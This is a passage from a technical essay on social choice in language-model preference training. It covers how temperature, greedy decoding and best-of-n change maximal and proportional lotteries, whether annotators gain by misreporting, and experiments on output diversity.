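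The table shows how decoding temperature changes the lottery in the cycle example, treating each answer as a single token. The last column gives the answer that people most often prefer to the model's output, counting identical answers as half a win.

| T | a, b, c | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27%, 27%, 46% | a, preferred 53% of the time |
| 1 | 20%, 20%, 60% | none, all at 50% |
| 0.5 | 9%, 9%, 82% | b, preferred 55% of the time |
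| 0.25 | 1%, 1%, 98% | b, preferred 59% of the time |
| Limit at zero | 0%, 0%, 100% | b, preferred 60% of the time |

Every opponent wins 50% of the time against the lottery only at T = 1. Lowering the temperature makes c more likely, which favours b, because b beats c. Raising the temperature moves the lottery towards equal probabilities, which favours a, the Borda winner, because the Borda winner is the strongest opponent of an even three-way split.

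The loss to the strongest opponent can be larger. In a cycle of three answers, each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the three margins add up to at most one. Greedy decoding returns the answer whose two rivals have the largest margin between them. That answer loses to one of those rivals by a margin that must therefore be below one half, so the share of people who prefer that rival can approach 75% but not reach it.

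Best-of-n fails in a different way if the drafts are chosen by a standard reward model, whose rewards follow the Borda order (a, c, b). With four drafts from the maximal lottery, best-of-n returns a 59% of the time and c 41%, and people prefer c to this output 56% of the time. With very many drafts, it always returns a, which loses to c by three votes to two. Greedy decoding and best-of-n therefore pick different answers from the same trained policy, and in both cases a majority prefers another answer.

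### Which lotteries a change of temperature leaves alone

A distribution survives a change of temperature only if p(y)^(1/T) / Z = p(y), where Z rescales the total to one. For every answer with positive probability, dividing by p(y) gives

p(y)^(1/T − 1) = Z.

The right-hand side is the same for all answers. Unless T = 1, the left-hand side depends on p(y), so all the answers the model can return must have the same probability. The only unchanged distributions therefore have a single possible answer or are uniform over several.

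Trauger and Tewari reach the corresponding result for text generation. They call a decoder *consistent* if its expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the model's next-token probabilities approach the true ones. When the aim is to reproduce a distribution, they measure loss by cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y) over texts y drawn from the true distribution, where q(y) is the probability that the decoder returns y. Sampling at temperature one is always consistent by this measure, but sampling at any other temperature is consistent only if the true distribution is deterministic or uniform. They were writing about the distribution of human language, but the result applies equally to a maximal lottery.

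Ordinary software applies temperature to tokens, so the condition applies to each next-token distribution. Suppose a model chooses between X and Y with equal probability, and Y has two equally likely wordings. The three texts have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, but every choice of token is an even split. Token-level temperature therefore changes nothing, whereas applying T = 0.5 to whole texts would raise the probability of X to 67%.

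Trauger and Tewari also prove that at low temperatures the loss grows in proportion to 1/T. For the cycle, the loss is 0.95 at T = 1, 1.08 at T = 0.5, 4.4 at T = 0.1 and 8.8 at T = 0.05. Greedy decoding has an infinite loss because it gives a and b no probability.

When there is a Condorcet winner, an exactly trained maximal lottery always returns it, whatever the temperature or number of drafts. For the five people's colours, that answer is blue. Lowering the temperature can help a model whose training included a KL penalty. At β = 20, the regularised von Neumann winner returned blue 83% of the time, and T = 0.5 raises this to about 97%. The same temperature can therefore improve the answers to one prompt and worsen them for another, depending on whether the majorities form a cycle.

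The uniform case gives less protection in practice, because a trained model rarely assigns exactly equal probabilities, and greedy decoding always returns the most likely option, however small its lead. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' two models for the symmetric cycle would then behave alike, each always returning one arbitrary colour.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* claims a related advantage for lotteries. In its example, three types of people, with population shares of 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2, have preferences that form a cycle. The von Neumann winner returns the first two answers with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and the third with probability 1/3 − ε. These probabilities change gradually as ε passes zero, whereas a policy that maximises reward jumps from one answer to another. Greedy decoding brings the jump back, because the model returns one of the first two answers, which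 tie for the highest probability, when ε is slightly positive, and always returns the third when ε is slightly negative.

### Which axioms survive cooling

Changing the temperature never gives probability to an answer that had none, so dominated answers keep zero probability at every T and the model remains strictly Pareto efficient. It also remains Condorcet consistent. No deterministic rule satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency, so we should expect greedy decoding to fail at least one of them, and it fails both.

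An example of population consistency uses two groups. The first has 20 people, whose rankings have the same proportions as those of the five people in the cycle. Its maximal lottery returns c 60% of the time. The second has 13 people, whose majorities form a cycle in the opposite direction. They prefer b to a by twelve to one, a to c by seven to six, and c to b by seven to six. Their maximal lottery returns c 85% of the time. Greedy decoding would return c for either group.

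When the groups merge, a beats b by 17 to 16, b beats c by 18 to 15, and c beats a by 18 to 15. The lottery for all 33 people is 43% a, 43% b and 14% c. Greedy decoding therefore returns a or b, even though it returned c for each group separately. Sampling at temperature one doesn't violate the axiom here, because the two groups had different lotteries.

Composition consistency fails because low temperatures cause vote-splitting. If c's 60% is divided equally among ten wordings that each begin with a different token, each wording has 6%, while a and b have 20% each. At T = 0.5 the totals are 34% for a, 34% for b and 31% for c, and c's total approaches zero as T does. People have no preference among the wordings, so many ways of dividing c's probability are equally maximal, and training determines which one the model learns.

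### Proportional lotteries

A maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, even if a minority prefers something else. Developers who want every group represented need a different target. Random dictatorship is the simplest, but Kim and colleagues prove that no method can learn it from pairwise comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The proof compares two populations. In the first, a third of the people rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 1, 3, and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. In the second, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and the rest rank them 3, 2, 1. In both populations, two thirds prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 2 to 3. The comparison data are therefore identical, but random dictatorship gives each answer a probability of one third in the first population, and gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of two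 thirds, zero and one third in the second. A developer could avoid the problem by asking each annotator for their favourite answer.

Pairwise data still limit how large each group can be. Everyone whose favourite is y prefers it in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed

u(y) = the lowest share of people who prefer y to any one alternative.

Kim and colleagues' method gives each answer a probability proportional to u(y). In the colour example, u is 0.4 for red, because two of the five people prefer it to blue, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green. The method therefore returns red 40% of the time and blue 60%, the same as random dictatorship. In the cycle, its probabilities also match the shares of first choices, which are 40% for a, 20% for b and 40% for c.

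The match is not always exact, because u(y) is only an upper limit. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers a, b, c, 35% rank them c, b, a, and 25% rank them b, a, c. Then 60% prefer b to a and 65% prefer b to c, so u(b) is 0.6. The method returns a, b and c 30%, 44% and 26% of the time, respectively, so the compromise answer b gets far more than its 25% share of first choices.

In general, each answer gets at least 1 / Σu times its share of first choices, where Σu is the sum of all the limits. This factor is 74% here, and a developer can calculate it from the comparison data. No method can guarantee a factor above 2/M for every population with M answers, because if every contest is an even split, the data are the same for every answer, even though half the people might rank one of them first.

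Kim and colleagues compare their method with three standard rules. Pareto efficiency has its weaker form in this table.

| Rule | Learnable from pairs | Monotonicity | Pareto efficiency | Proportionality | Bounded manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda winner (RLHF without a KL penalty) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
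| Kim and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method appears to win this comparison easily, but the table omits the axioms that favour maximal lotteries. The method fails Condorcet consistency, as any proportional rule must.

### From proportional shares to the Condorcet winner

Developers who want some of each can use a version with a parameter s:

π(y) ∝ u(y) · exp(s · u(y)).

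Kim and colleagues call the parameter β, but it is unrelated to the tilt strength. At s = 0 this is the proportional method. As s grows without limit, the model always returns the answer with the highest u, which is the *minimax Condorcet* rule. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule because it gets more than half the votes in every contest, and every other answer gets less than half in at least one.

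Lowering the decoding temperature of the proportional model leads to the same winner. It gives

π_T(y) ∝ u(y)^(1/T) = u(y) · exp((1/T − 1) · log u(y)),

which has the same form as the softmax version, with log u in place of u. In the colour example, blue reaches 90% at s ≈ 9 or at T ≈ 0.18. Greedy decoding therefore turns this model into a Condorcet rule, if training was exact and each answer has one wording. Cooling an RLHF model with a uniform base policy leads to the Borda winner instead, and cooling random dictatorship leads to the answer with the most first choices. With the 40%, 35% and 25% groups above, cooling random dictatorship returns a, while cooling Kim and colleagues' model returns b, the Condorcet winner.

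On the way to that limit, temperature reduces the share of the least popular answers more than s does, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. Suppose u is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three answers. At T = 0.5, the model returns them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. Setting s to about 2.6 gives the first answer the same 78%, but leaves 18% and 4% for the others. Temperature also splits votes among wordings, which s avoids because it takes effect in training, before the model generates any words.

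### How well the proportional method works

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They drew 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs and averaged the results. They measured each method's win rate against a film chosen uniformly at random, and α, the lowest ratio of any film's probability to its share of first choices. RLHF had a win rate of 77.8% and Nash learning 77.1%, but α was zero for both. The proportional method had a win rate of 59.9% and an α of 0.49. As s increased, its win rate rose to 77.8% and its α fell to zero.

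The language model experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on three tasks. One used ten questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. The other two used prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, with groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The table gives the win rate against the original model, followed by α.

| Training | Colours | Expertise | Style |
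|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 61.6%, 0.088 | 76.1%, 0.143 | 84.0%, 0.501 |
| s = 0.0001 | 68.8%, 0.024 | 76.1%, 0.142 | 84.3%, 0.420 |
| s = 1 | 84.3%, 0.0003 | 76.4%, 0.127 | 85.3%, 0.364 |
| DPO | 85.7%, 0.0000 | 77.0%, 0.132 | 84.8%, 0.379 |

The colour results show the expected trade-off, but the formula cannot explain its size. Since u is at most one, setting s to 0.0001 changes the ratio between two answers by at most 0.01%, yet α fell by almost three quarters. Even s = 1 changes the ratio by a factor of at most 2.7, but the measured α fell by a factor of almost 300. Either the trained models missed their targets, or the parameter has a stronger effect in the large-scale training algorithm than in the formula.

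Even at s = 0, an α of 0.088 means that at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as proportionality requires. On expertise and style, the gap between the proportional method and DPO was smaller. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker trade-off there to noise from using GPT-4.1 to judge which group each answer belonged to. They call the results initial evidence that the method scales, and note that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

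## Can annotators gain by misreporting, and does decoding change that?

So far the annotators have reported their real preferences. Suppose instead that one of the three people who rank the colours blue, red, green suspects that red is about to win, and so labels green as better than red. The false label reduces the wins of red, blue's only serious rival, from seven to six, and doesn't change blue's. Voting theorists call this tactic *burying*. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can benefit from misreporting their preferences. When the rule produces a lottery, to benefit means to raise one's expected utility.

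### Rules that name a winner

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that a rule that picks one winner from three or more alternatives cannot be strategyproof if every alternative can win under some set of ballots and no single voter has full control (as stated in Procaccia, 2010, *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*).

If the base policy and the comparison set are fixed, greedy decoding turns the annotators' reports into a single answer, so the theorem applies. Either one annotator decides everything, at most two answers can win, or someone can sometimes gain by lying. No one can gain by lying in a majority vote between two answers, because the only possible lie is a vote for the answer the annotator likes less.

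### What a lottery can achieve

Lotteries leave more room. In 1977 Gibbard showed that a lottery rule is strategyproof exactly when it is a random mixture of two simple types of rule. A *unilateral* rule looks at only one person's ranking, and a *duple* only ever chooses between two fixed answers. (Each must itself be strategyproof.)

*Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) also restates Gibbard's theorem as two tests. When a voter moves an answer up one place, that answer's probability must not fall. The probabilities of all answers other than the two that swapped places must stay the same. Gibbard called the second property *localizedness*, and it is the one that most decoding methods violate.

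Salvador Barberà showed that every rule that also treats all voters alike and all answers alike is a mixture of two kinds of lottery. A *point-voting* lottery sets an answer's probability by its place in each person's ranking. A *supporting-size* lottery sets it by how many people prefer the answer to each rival.

The rule that makes probabilities proportional to Borda scores belongs to both families. For the five people, it gives red 7/15, blue 6/15 and green 2/15. Procaccia's procedure produces such a lottery by drawing one person at random, then returning that person's first choice with probability 2/3 and their second choice with probability 1/3. Lying is useless because a person's ballot matters only if they are drawn, and then their true ranking puts the largest probability on the answer they like best.

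Other scoring schemes can also be strategyproof. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) uses Barberà's theorem to confirm this for a "harmonic" rule. Half the time, the rule picks uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks in proportion to scores that award 1, 1/2 and 1/3 of a point for first, second and third place. In the colours example, it gives blue 37%, red 36% and green 28%, so a strategyproof lottery can give the Condorcet winner the highest probability.

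A strategyproof lottery cannot strongly favour a Condorcet winner when there are many answers. Brandt and colleagues prove that no such lottery over m answers can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m, which is two thirds for three answers but 0.2% for a thousand. The proportional Borda lottery has the same ceiling, so with a thousand answers, even one that everyone ranks first is chosen only 0.2% of the time. Random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that never returns a dominated answer, and allowing dominated answers a small probability makes little difference. With three answers, a strategyproof rule that caps that probability at 1% must still act as a random dictatorship at least 97% of the time.

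Lowering the temperature can let annotators gain by misreporting, even under random dictatorship. In the earlier population, 40% rank three answers a, b, c, 35% rank them c, b, a, and 25% rank them b, a, c. At temperature one, c's supporters would hurt themselves by naming b. At temperature zero, the model returns a, which has the most first choices but is the answer they like least. If they all name b instead, b gets 60% of the reported first choices and the model returns it.

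### Why exponentiating the scores invites burying

Preference training does not make probabilities proportional to scores. It exponentiates them, as in

π(y) ∝ exp(s · Borda(y)),

where s sets how sharply the lottery favours high scores. IPO with a uniform base policy follows this form. The table shows what happens when one of blue's supporters buries red, which lowers red's Borda score from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises green's from 0.2 to 0.3. To decide whether the lie pays, put this person's utility at 100 for blue and 0 for green. The last column gives the utility of red below which lying is worthwhile. Percentages are for red, blue and green.

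| Lottery | Honest reports | One person buries red | Lie pays if red is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to Borda score | 47%, 40%, 13% | 40%, 40%, 20% | never pays |
| Exponential, s = 1 | 40%, 36%, 24% | 36%, 36%, 27% | 14 |
| Exponential, s = 10 | 73%, 27%, 0.5% | 49%, 49%, 2% | 92 |

In the proportional lottery, any probability that red loses goes to green, which the liar likes less, and blue stays at 40%. This is an example of localizedness. It depends on linearity, meaning that a tenth of a point changes an option's probability by the same amount whichever option it is.

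This no longer holds with exponentiation. At s = 10, red's weight falls from exp(7) to exp(6), a loss of about 693, while green's rises from exp(2) to exp(3), a gain of about 13. Blue's weight stays the same while the total shrinks, so blue's probability rises from 27% to 49%. When s is small, the exponential curve is close to a straight line, and the lie benefits only people who think red is nearly as bad as green.

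### How much one person can change

An exponential lottery can be manipulable and still give each annotator very little power. Suppose there are N people with equal weight. One person can move any Borda score by at most 1/N, so they can multiply an answer's weight by at most exp(s/N) and divide a rival's by at most the same amount. The odds between two answers therefore change by a factor of at most

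exp(2s/N).

With 1,000 people, the factor is about 1.02 at s = 10 and about 7.4 at s = 1,000. An uneven base policy doesn't change this limit, because it multiplies the odds by the same amount before and after the lie.

Computer scientists know this lottery as the *exponential mechanism* from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results that reveal little about any one person. Differential privacy requires that changing one person's data multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), where ε is 2s/N here. This also limits how much a person can gain by lying. If the worst answer has utility zero, misreporting can multiply a person's expected utility by at most exp(ε), a gain of at most 2% at s = 10.

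Sampling whole answers at temperature T replaces s with s/T. For a lottery with s = 10 and 1,000 annotators, the limit rises from 1.02 at T = 1 to 1.22 at T = 0.1 and 7.4 at T = 0.01, and it grows without bound as T approaches zero. Coordinated groups also raise the limit, because k people acting together can move a score by k/N. At s = 10, a hundred coordinated annotators, or one annotator who supplies a tenth of the labels, have the same limit as a single annotator at s = 1,000.

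For a model trained with RLHF, the bound is only a guide, because fitted rewards are not linear in Borda scores. In the colour example, the gaps between rewards are about three times the gaps between Borda scores, so β = 1 behaves roughly like s = 3. Near unanimity, rewards change much faster with Borda scores. If 999 of 1,000 people prefer one of two answers and one of the 999 reports the opposite preference, the fitted odds fall from 999 to 499. But at β = 1 with a uniform base policy, the probability of the majority's answer falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

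The next table shows how lowering the sampling temperature affects the incentive to misreport when the rewards are refit after the lie. It uses a uniform base policy and β = 1.

| T | Honest reports | One person buries red | Lie pays if red is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51%, 38%, 11% | 41%, 41%, 18% | 33 |
| 0.5 | 63%, 34%, 3% | 46%, 46%, 8% | 68 |
| 0.25 | 77%, 23%, 0.2% | 49%, 49%, 2% | 95 |
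| Limit at zero | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 100 |

At T = 1, burying red gains blue about 3 percentage points but gives green 7, and the added chance of getting green makes many of blue's supporters prefer to be honest. At T = 0.25, the same lie gains blue 26 points and carries almost no risk, because green hardly ever appears.

### Burying under best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so a false label has no effect unless it changes that order, in which case the probabilities jump. The table shows what happens in the five-person example as more of blue's three supporters bury red (rank it falsely low), with four drafts sampled from a uniform base policy.

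| People who bury red | Pairwise wins (red, blue, green) | Best-of-4 (red, blue, green) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 6, 2 | 80%, 19%, 1% |
| 1 | 6, 6, 3 | 49%, 49%, 1% |
| 2 | 5, 6, 4 | 19%, 80%, 1% |
| 3 | 4, 6, 5 | 1%, 80%, 19% |

If one of blue's supporters lies, blue ties with red, and best-of-n breaks the tie at random. If two lie, blue comes first. Red's two supporters cannot retaliate, because they already rank blue last. A third liar only does harm, since blue has already won and the extra false label lifts green above red. Green now appears in 19% of conversations, even though all five people prefer red to it. Under the proportional Borda lottery, blue would have had 40% in every row.

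In a large pool, a single annotator almost never changes the result. Suppose the example is scaled up to 400 people who rank red first and 600 who rank blue first. The first 199 people who bury red change nothing, the 200th creates a tie, and the 201st puts blue ahead. An individual therefore has little reason to misreport unless they expect a near tie, but an organised group of just over a fifth of the pool can reverse the result. Developers can limit the size of the jump by drawing fewer drafts, since at n = 2 blue rises only from 33% to 56%.

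Other selection methods also become strategyproof when there are only two drafts. Soft best-of-2 at β = 1 can amount to letting one random person choose between two random drafts, and nobody gains by lying about which of two fixed answers they prefer.

The same reasoning applies to a method Procaccia describes, which draws two alternatives at random and picks the one the majority prefers. A developer could imitate it by replacing the reward model with one that predicts the majority's choice between the two drafts. Ordinary best-of-2 lacks this protection against misreporting because its reward model uses labels about green to decide between red and blue. A pairwise model would lack it too if its shared parameters let labels about one pair influence another. The protection disappears with three or more drafts because some shortlists then contain three different answers.

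### Strategic annotators in preference training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the final policy. Each annotator values answers according to a weighted sum of known features, and can lie by labelling pairs of answers as someone with different weights would. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across annotators.

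Their simplest example has two annotators and two features. The first annotator cares only about the first feature, and the second only about the second. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0), so a wins with a total value of 1 against 3/4, and the first annotator gets 1/2. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's apparent total drops to 1/2 while b's stays at 3/4, so b wins and the first annotator gets 3/4 instead.

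This example assumes that the developer returns the answer with the highest total. If the model instead samples answers with probabilities proportional to exp(total), the lie raises the probability of b from 44% to 56%, and the liar gains about 0.03 instead of 0.25.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one annotator falsely claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values. The lie lowers average value from near its maximum to near zero, and the annotator gains very little. Requiring strict strategyproofness does not solve the problem, because in the worst case any strategyproof method achieves only 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of annotators. This can happen when each annotator has a favourite that is almost worthless to everyone else, but all of them share a second choice that they value nearly as much, because a strategyproof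 method cannot reliably find that shared choice.

Their compromise, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate reward to each annotator, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst weights consistent with the statistical error. If each person's reported weights were known exactly, nobody could gain by lying, because someone whose weight has the opposite sign from the median cannot change the median's sign by exaggerating. With n labels per person and d features, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The proof relies on the strong assumption that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others.

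Here sampling can increase the incentive to lie. The method's policy pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction given by the sign of the median weight, so the weight's size does not matter. It would matter if a developer used the median weights to tilt a base policy and sampled from the result. A person who mildly liked a feature might then raise the median by claiming to love it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable result for RLHF, also with utilities that are linear in fixed features. They consider a model that faces many questions, each with two possible actions. A *voting by issues* rule settles each question using only which action each person favours, and more support for an action never hurts it. They prove that every such rule is strategyproof. Linear utilities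 help escape Gibbard's restrictions because they rule out many of the preferences his theorem allows.

Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, approaches a rule of this kind as the annotators' choices become deterministic. The paper's precision parameter, β, describes how reliably annotators pick the option they prefer and is unrelated to decoding. It affects the incentive to misreport because noisy annotators can exaggerate their preferences. Someone who honestly picks an action 60% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, could push the model further by picking it every time. Annotators who already pick their preferred option every time can't exaggerate in this way.

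The result also requires the training questions to have the same distribution as the questions the model is used on, and it assumes that the model samples its choices. Under those conditions, each person's expected benefit is the same as if every question were answered with the label of a randomly drawn annotator. Greedy decoding breaks this equivalence. It would still be strategyproof if the model could match the label frequencies on each question separately, because it would then return the majority's choice. But a model with shared weights matches them only in aggregate, so false labels on one question can change the greedy answer to another.

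Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the mechanisms on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Their strategyproof mechanism, random dictatorship, lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare in all four cases, although in theory the loss could be unlimited. This suggests that worst-case results such as the 1/k bound may be too pessimistic about ordinary disagreements. The experiments did not test whether annotators misreport.

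### Capping a group's gain

Kim and colleagues set a weaker requirement, bounded manipulability, for groups that misreport. Let w be the share of people whose true favourite is y. However that group changes its reports, the probability of y must not exceed

γ₁ · w + γ₂, with γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

The cap reaches 100% only when the group is the whole population. In the strictest version, which random dictatorship satisfies, γ₁ = 1 and the cap equals w. The maximal lottery violates every version. In the colour example, blue's supporters are 60% of the population, but the maximal lottery gives them 100% of the output even when everyone is honest. The axiom therefore measures how over-represented a group can become, whether or not it has to lie.

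Kim and colleagues' own method, which makes probabilities proportional to u(y), the lowest share of people who prefer y to any one alternative, limits a manipulating group to

u(y) / (u(y) + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w) / 2.

The population with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% illustrates this cap. With honest reports, a gets 30%, b 44% and c 26%. If a's supporters falsely rank b below c, only b's own supporters prefer it to c, and u(b) falls from 0.6 to 0.25. The result is 40% a, 25% b and 35% c. The lie gains a's supporters 10 points, which takes them to their cap, and happens to restore every group's proportional share. It benefits only those who value b at less than about 53 on a scale where a is 100 and c is 0.

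In the film experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues measured how much a group raised its favourite's probability through manipulation. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF without a KL penalty, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the softmax version of their method with s = 1. The method's advantage over RLHF and Nash learning disappeared at large s, as it approached a rule that selects a single winner.

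Lowering the decoding temperature can push an answer's share above the cap even when everyone reports truthfully. For the five people, the proportional method returns blue 60% of the time, and even the loose limit of (1 + w)/2 allows only 80%. At T = 0.25, with one wording per colour, the model returns blue 84% of the time.

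## What do experiments show about real models?

In the colour example, we could calculate every probability from the five people's rankings. Researchers who study a real model usually have to estimate its probabilities by asking it the same question many times, and they rarely know whose preferences it was trained on.

### A choice of 300 airports

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, gave language models a list of 300 US airports and asked where a traveller would fly. In a pilot with Llama-3.3-70B and departures from Indianapolis, they compared asking for a single destination per call with asking the model to write out a probability for each destination.

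| Method | T | Calls | Different destinations | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 0.2 | 300 | 1 | 100% |
| Single choice | 1.0 | 300 | 2 | 100% |
| Written probabilities | 0.2 | 20 | 35 | 58% |
| Written probabilities | 1.0 | 18 | 34 | 46% |

With single choices at T = 1.0, the model named Chicago O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway 3% of the time. It was already close to naming one winner, and both airports are in the same city. At T = 0.2, answer-level cooling would turn those 97-to-3 odds into about 35 million to one, and all 300 calls returned O'Hare.

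When the model writes out probabilities, temperature acts on the text of the list and only indirectly on the lottery it describes. Greedy decoding can therefore return a list that divides the probability among many airports. Huang and colleagues had models write out probabilities in their main experiments, usually with 20 calls per condition at T = 0.2, and repeated the experiments at T = 0. For Indianapolis, the 70-billion-parameter model named 32 destinations across its 20 lists at T = 0.2 and 27 at T = 0. An 8-billion-parameter model named 100 at both settings.

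They also tested ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, with three departure airports, two traveller profiles and ten calls per combination. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the average number of destinations rose from 30.5 to 41.8, and the top five destinations' share of the probability fell from 57% to 49%. The averages moved up and down in between, so small temperature changes had no dependable effect. Changing the model had a larger effect. Across 20 traveller profiles at T = 0.2, the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models agreed on the most likely destination only 30% of the time.

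The task is good for measuring concentration and repeatability because the options are fixed and easy to count, but it is much less informative about contested questions. A model can fill in the list using information about busy airports from its training data, and leaving out Midway doesn't exclude anyone's opinion. A question about abortion or taxation divides people into groups with opposing views, and a model may refuse to answer it or present several sides. Huang and colleagues had no data on what travellers choose, so their results cannot show which of the two methods is closer to people's preferences, or which travellers either method represents. All nine of their models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how much of the concentration came from that training.

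### Similar answers at temperature one

Sampled answers to open-ended requests can also be very similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times at T = 1.0 with top-p sampling at 0.9. The researchers measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, where 1 means identical. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between a model's answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

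Two answers can have a high similarity score without containing the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The answers share a topic and often a format, which makes their embeddings similar. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so shared topics and formats do not explain the whole effect.

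To examine content more directly, Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, mostly with the same sampling settings. A language model then recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Some answers listed several metaphors, but of the 617 that settled on one, 85.1% chose a river. This is strong evidence of concentration on a single idea, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also think of rivers first.

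Some rare ideas may have disappeared during decoding because the top-p setting of 0.9 removes every alternative to a token whose probability is already 90% or more. Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2.0 with *min-p* sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. Even then, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p sampling may not increase diversity, so this result doesn't show that other methods would fail. In their experiments, changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity.

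Models also differ greatly in how they respond to temperature. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared people and models on word associations, with 100 repetitions for each cue word. At T = 2, Mistral gave an average of 33.8 different responses per cue, Llama 27.5, and Qwen only 2.6, while people gave 38.4. Qwen's first choice was so much more likely than the alternatives that doubling the usual temperature barely changed its responses.

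None of these experiments compares the same model before and after preference training with the same decoding settings, so the effect of that training is less certain. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) provides indirect evidence. Three models answered 240 arithmetic problems, once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures. Between greedy decoding and T = 1.0, the accuracy of a base model, OLMoE-7B, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%, while two instruction-tuned models stayed near 12% and 30%. Grover credits instruction tuning for this stability, and the stability would fit a more concentrated output distribution. But the base model was a different model from the two tuned ones, it solved few problems at any temperature, and arithmetic problems have correct answers, so we can learn little from this comparison about how training affects a model's handling of disagreement.

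### Different words, different views and the right shares

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In this hypothetical, 50% of people favour broad expansion, 30% favour expansion with exemptions and 20% favour keeping current access. A model that writes a hundred different paragraphs in favour of broad expansion varies only the wording. A model that gives each position a third of the time varies the substance, but to match the population it would have to give them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

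Raising the temperature can make a model's wording more varied while hardly changing the positions it expresses. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings for Chile, Mexico and the United States at temperatures between 0.2 and 2.0. Higher temperatures mainly changed the format and length of the responses. The ratings stayed largely the same, often clustering at 4 or 5, and most of the statistically significant differences were very small.

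A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first token commits a model to one side of a yes-or-no question 97% of the time, and each of ten later tokens is a choice between two equivalent wordings, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Moving from T = 1 to T = 1.5 raises the effective number of wordings on each side from about 150 to about 390, but the share of answers taking the minority position rises only from 3% to 9%. If 40% of the population holds that position, matching it would take a temperature of about 8.6, at which an ordinary model would write nonsense. That temperature would also distort the answers to a question that the model already answered in the right proportions, turning a split of 60 to 40 into 51 to 49.

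Temperature also cannot correct the order of the positions when each has a single wording. In the colour example, with a uniform base policy and β = 1, raising T from 1 to 2 leaves red ahead of blue, and only green, which everyone ranks below red, gains probability. At any temperature, this lottery differs from the distribution of the five people's first choices by at least about 22 percentage points, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences.

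The word-association experiment found a similar conflict in real models. At T = 1, models with less varied responses generally gave associations more typical of people. A model can therefore give as many different responses as people do without giving the same responses.

### Comparisons with survey populations

Surveys show what share of people give each answer, which the travel experiment did not. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from two versions of Phi-3, a small language model, with human answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs and values. The researchers prompted one version to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans, women or conservatives. The other, OpinionGPT, had been fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. In the main experiment, each version answered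 every question 500 times at T = 0.9.

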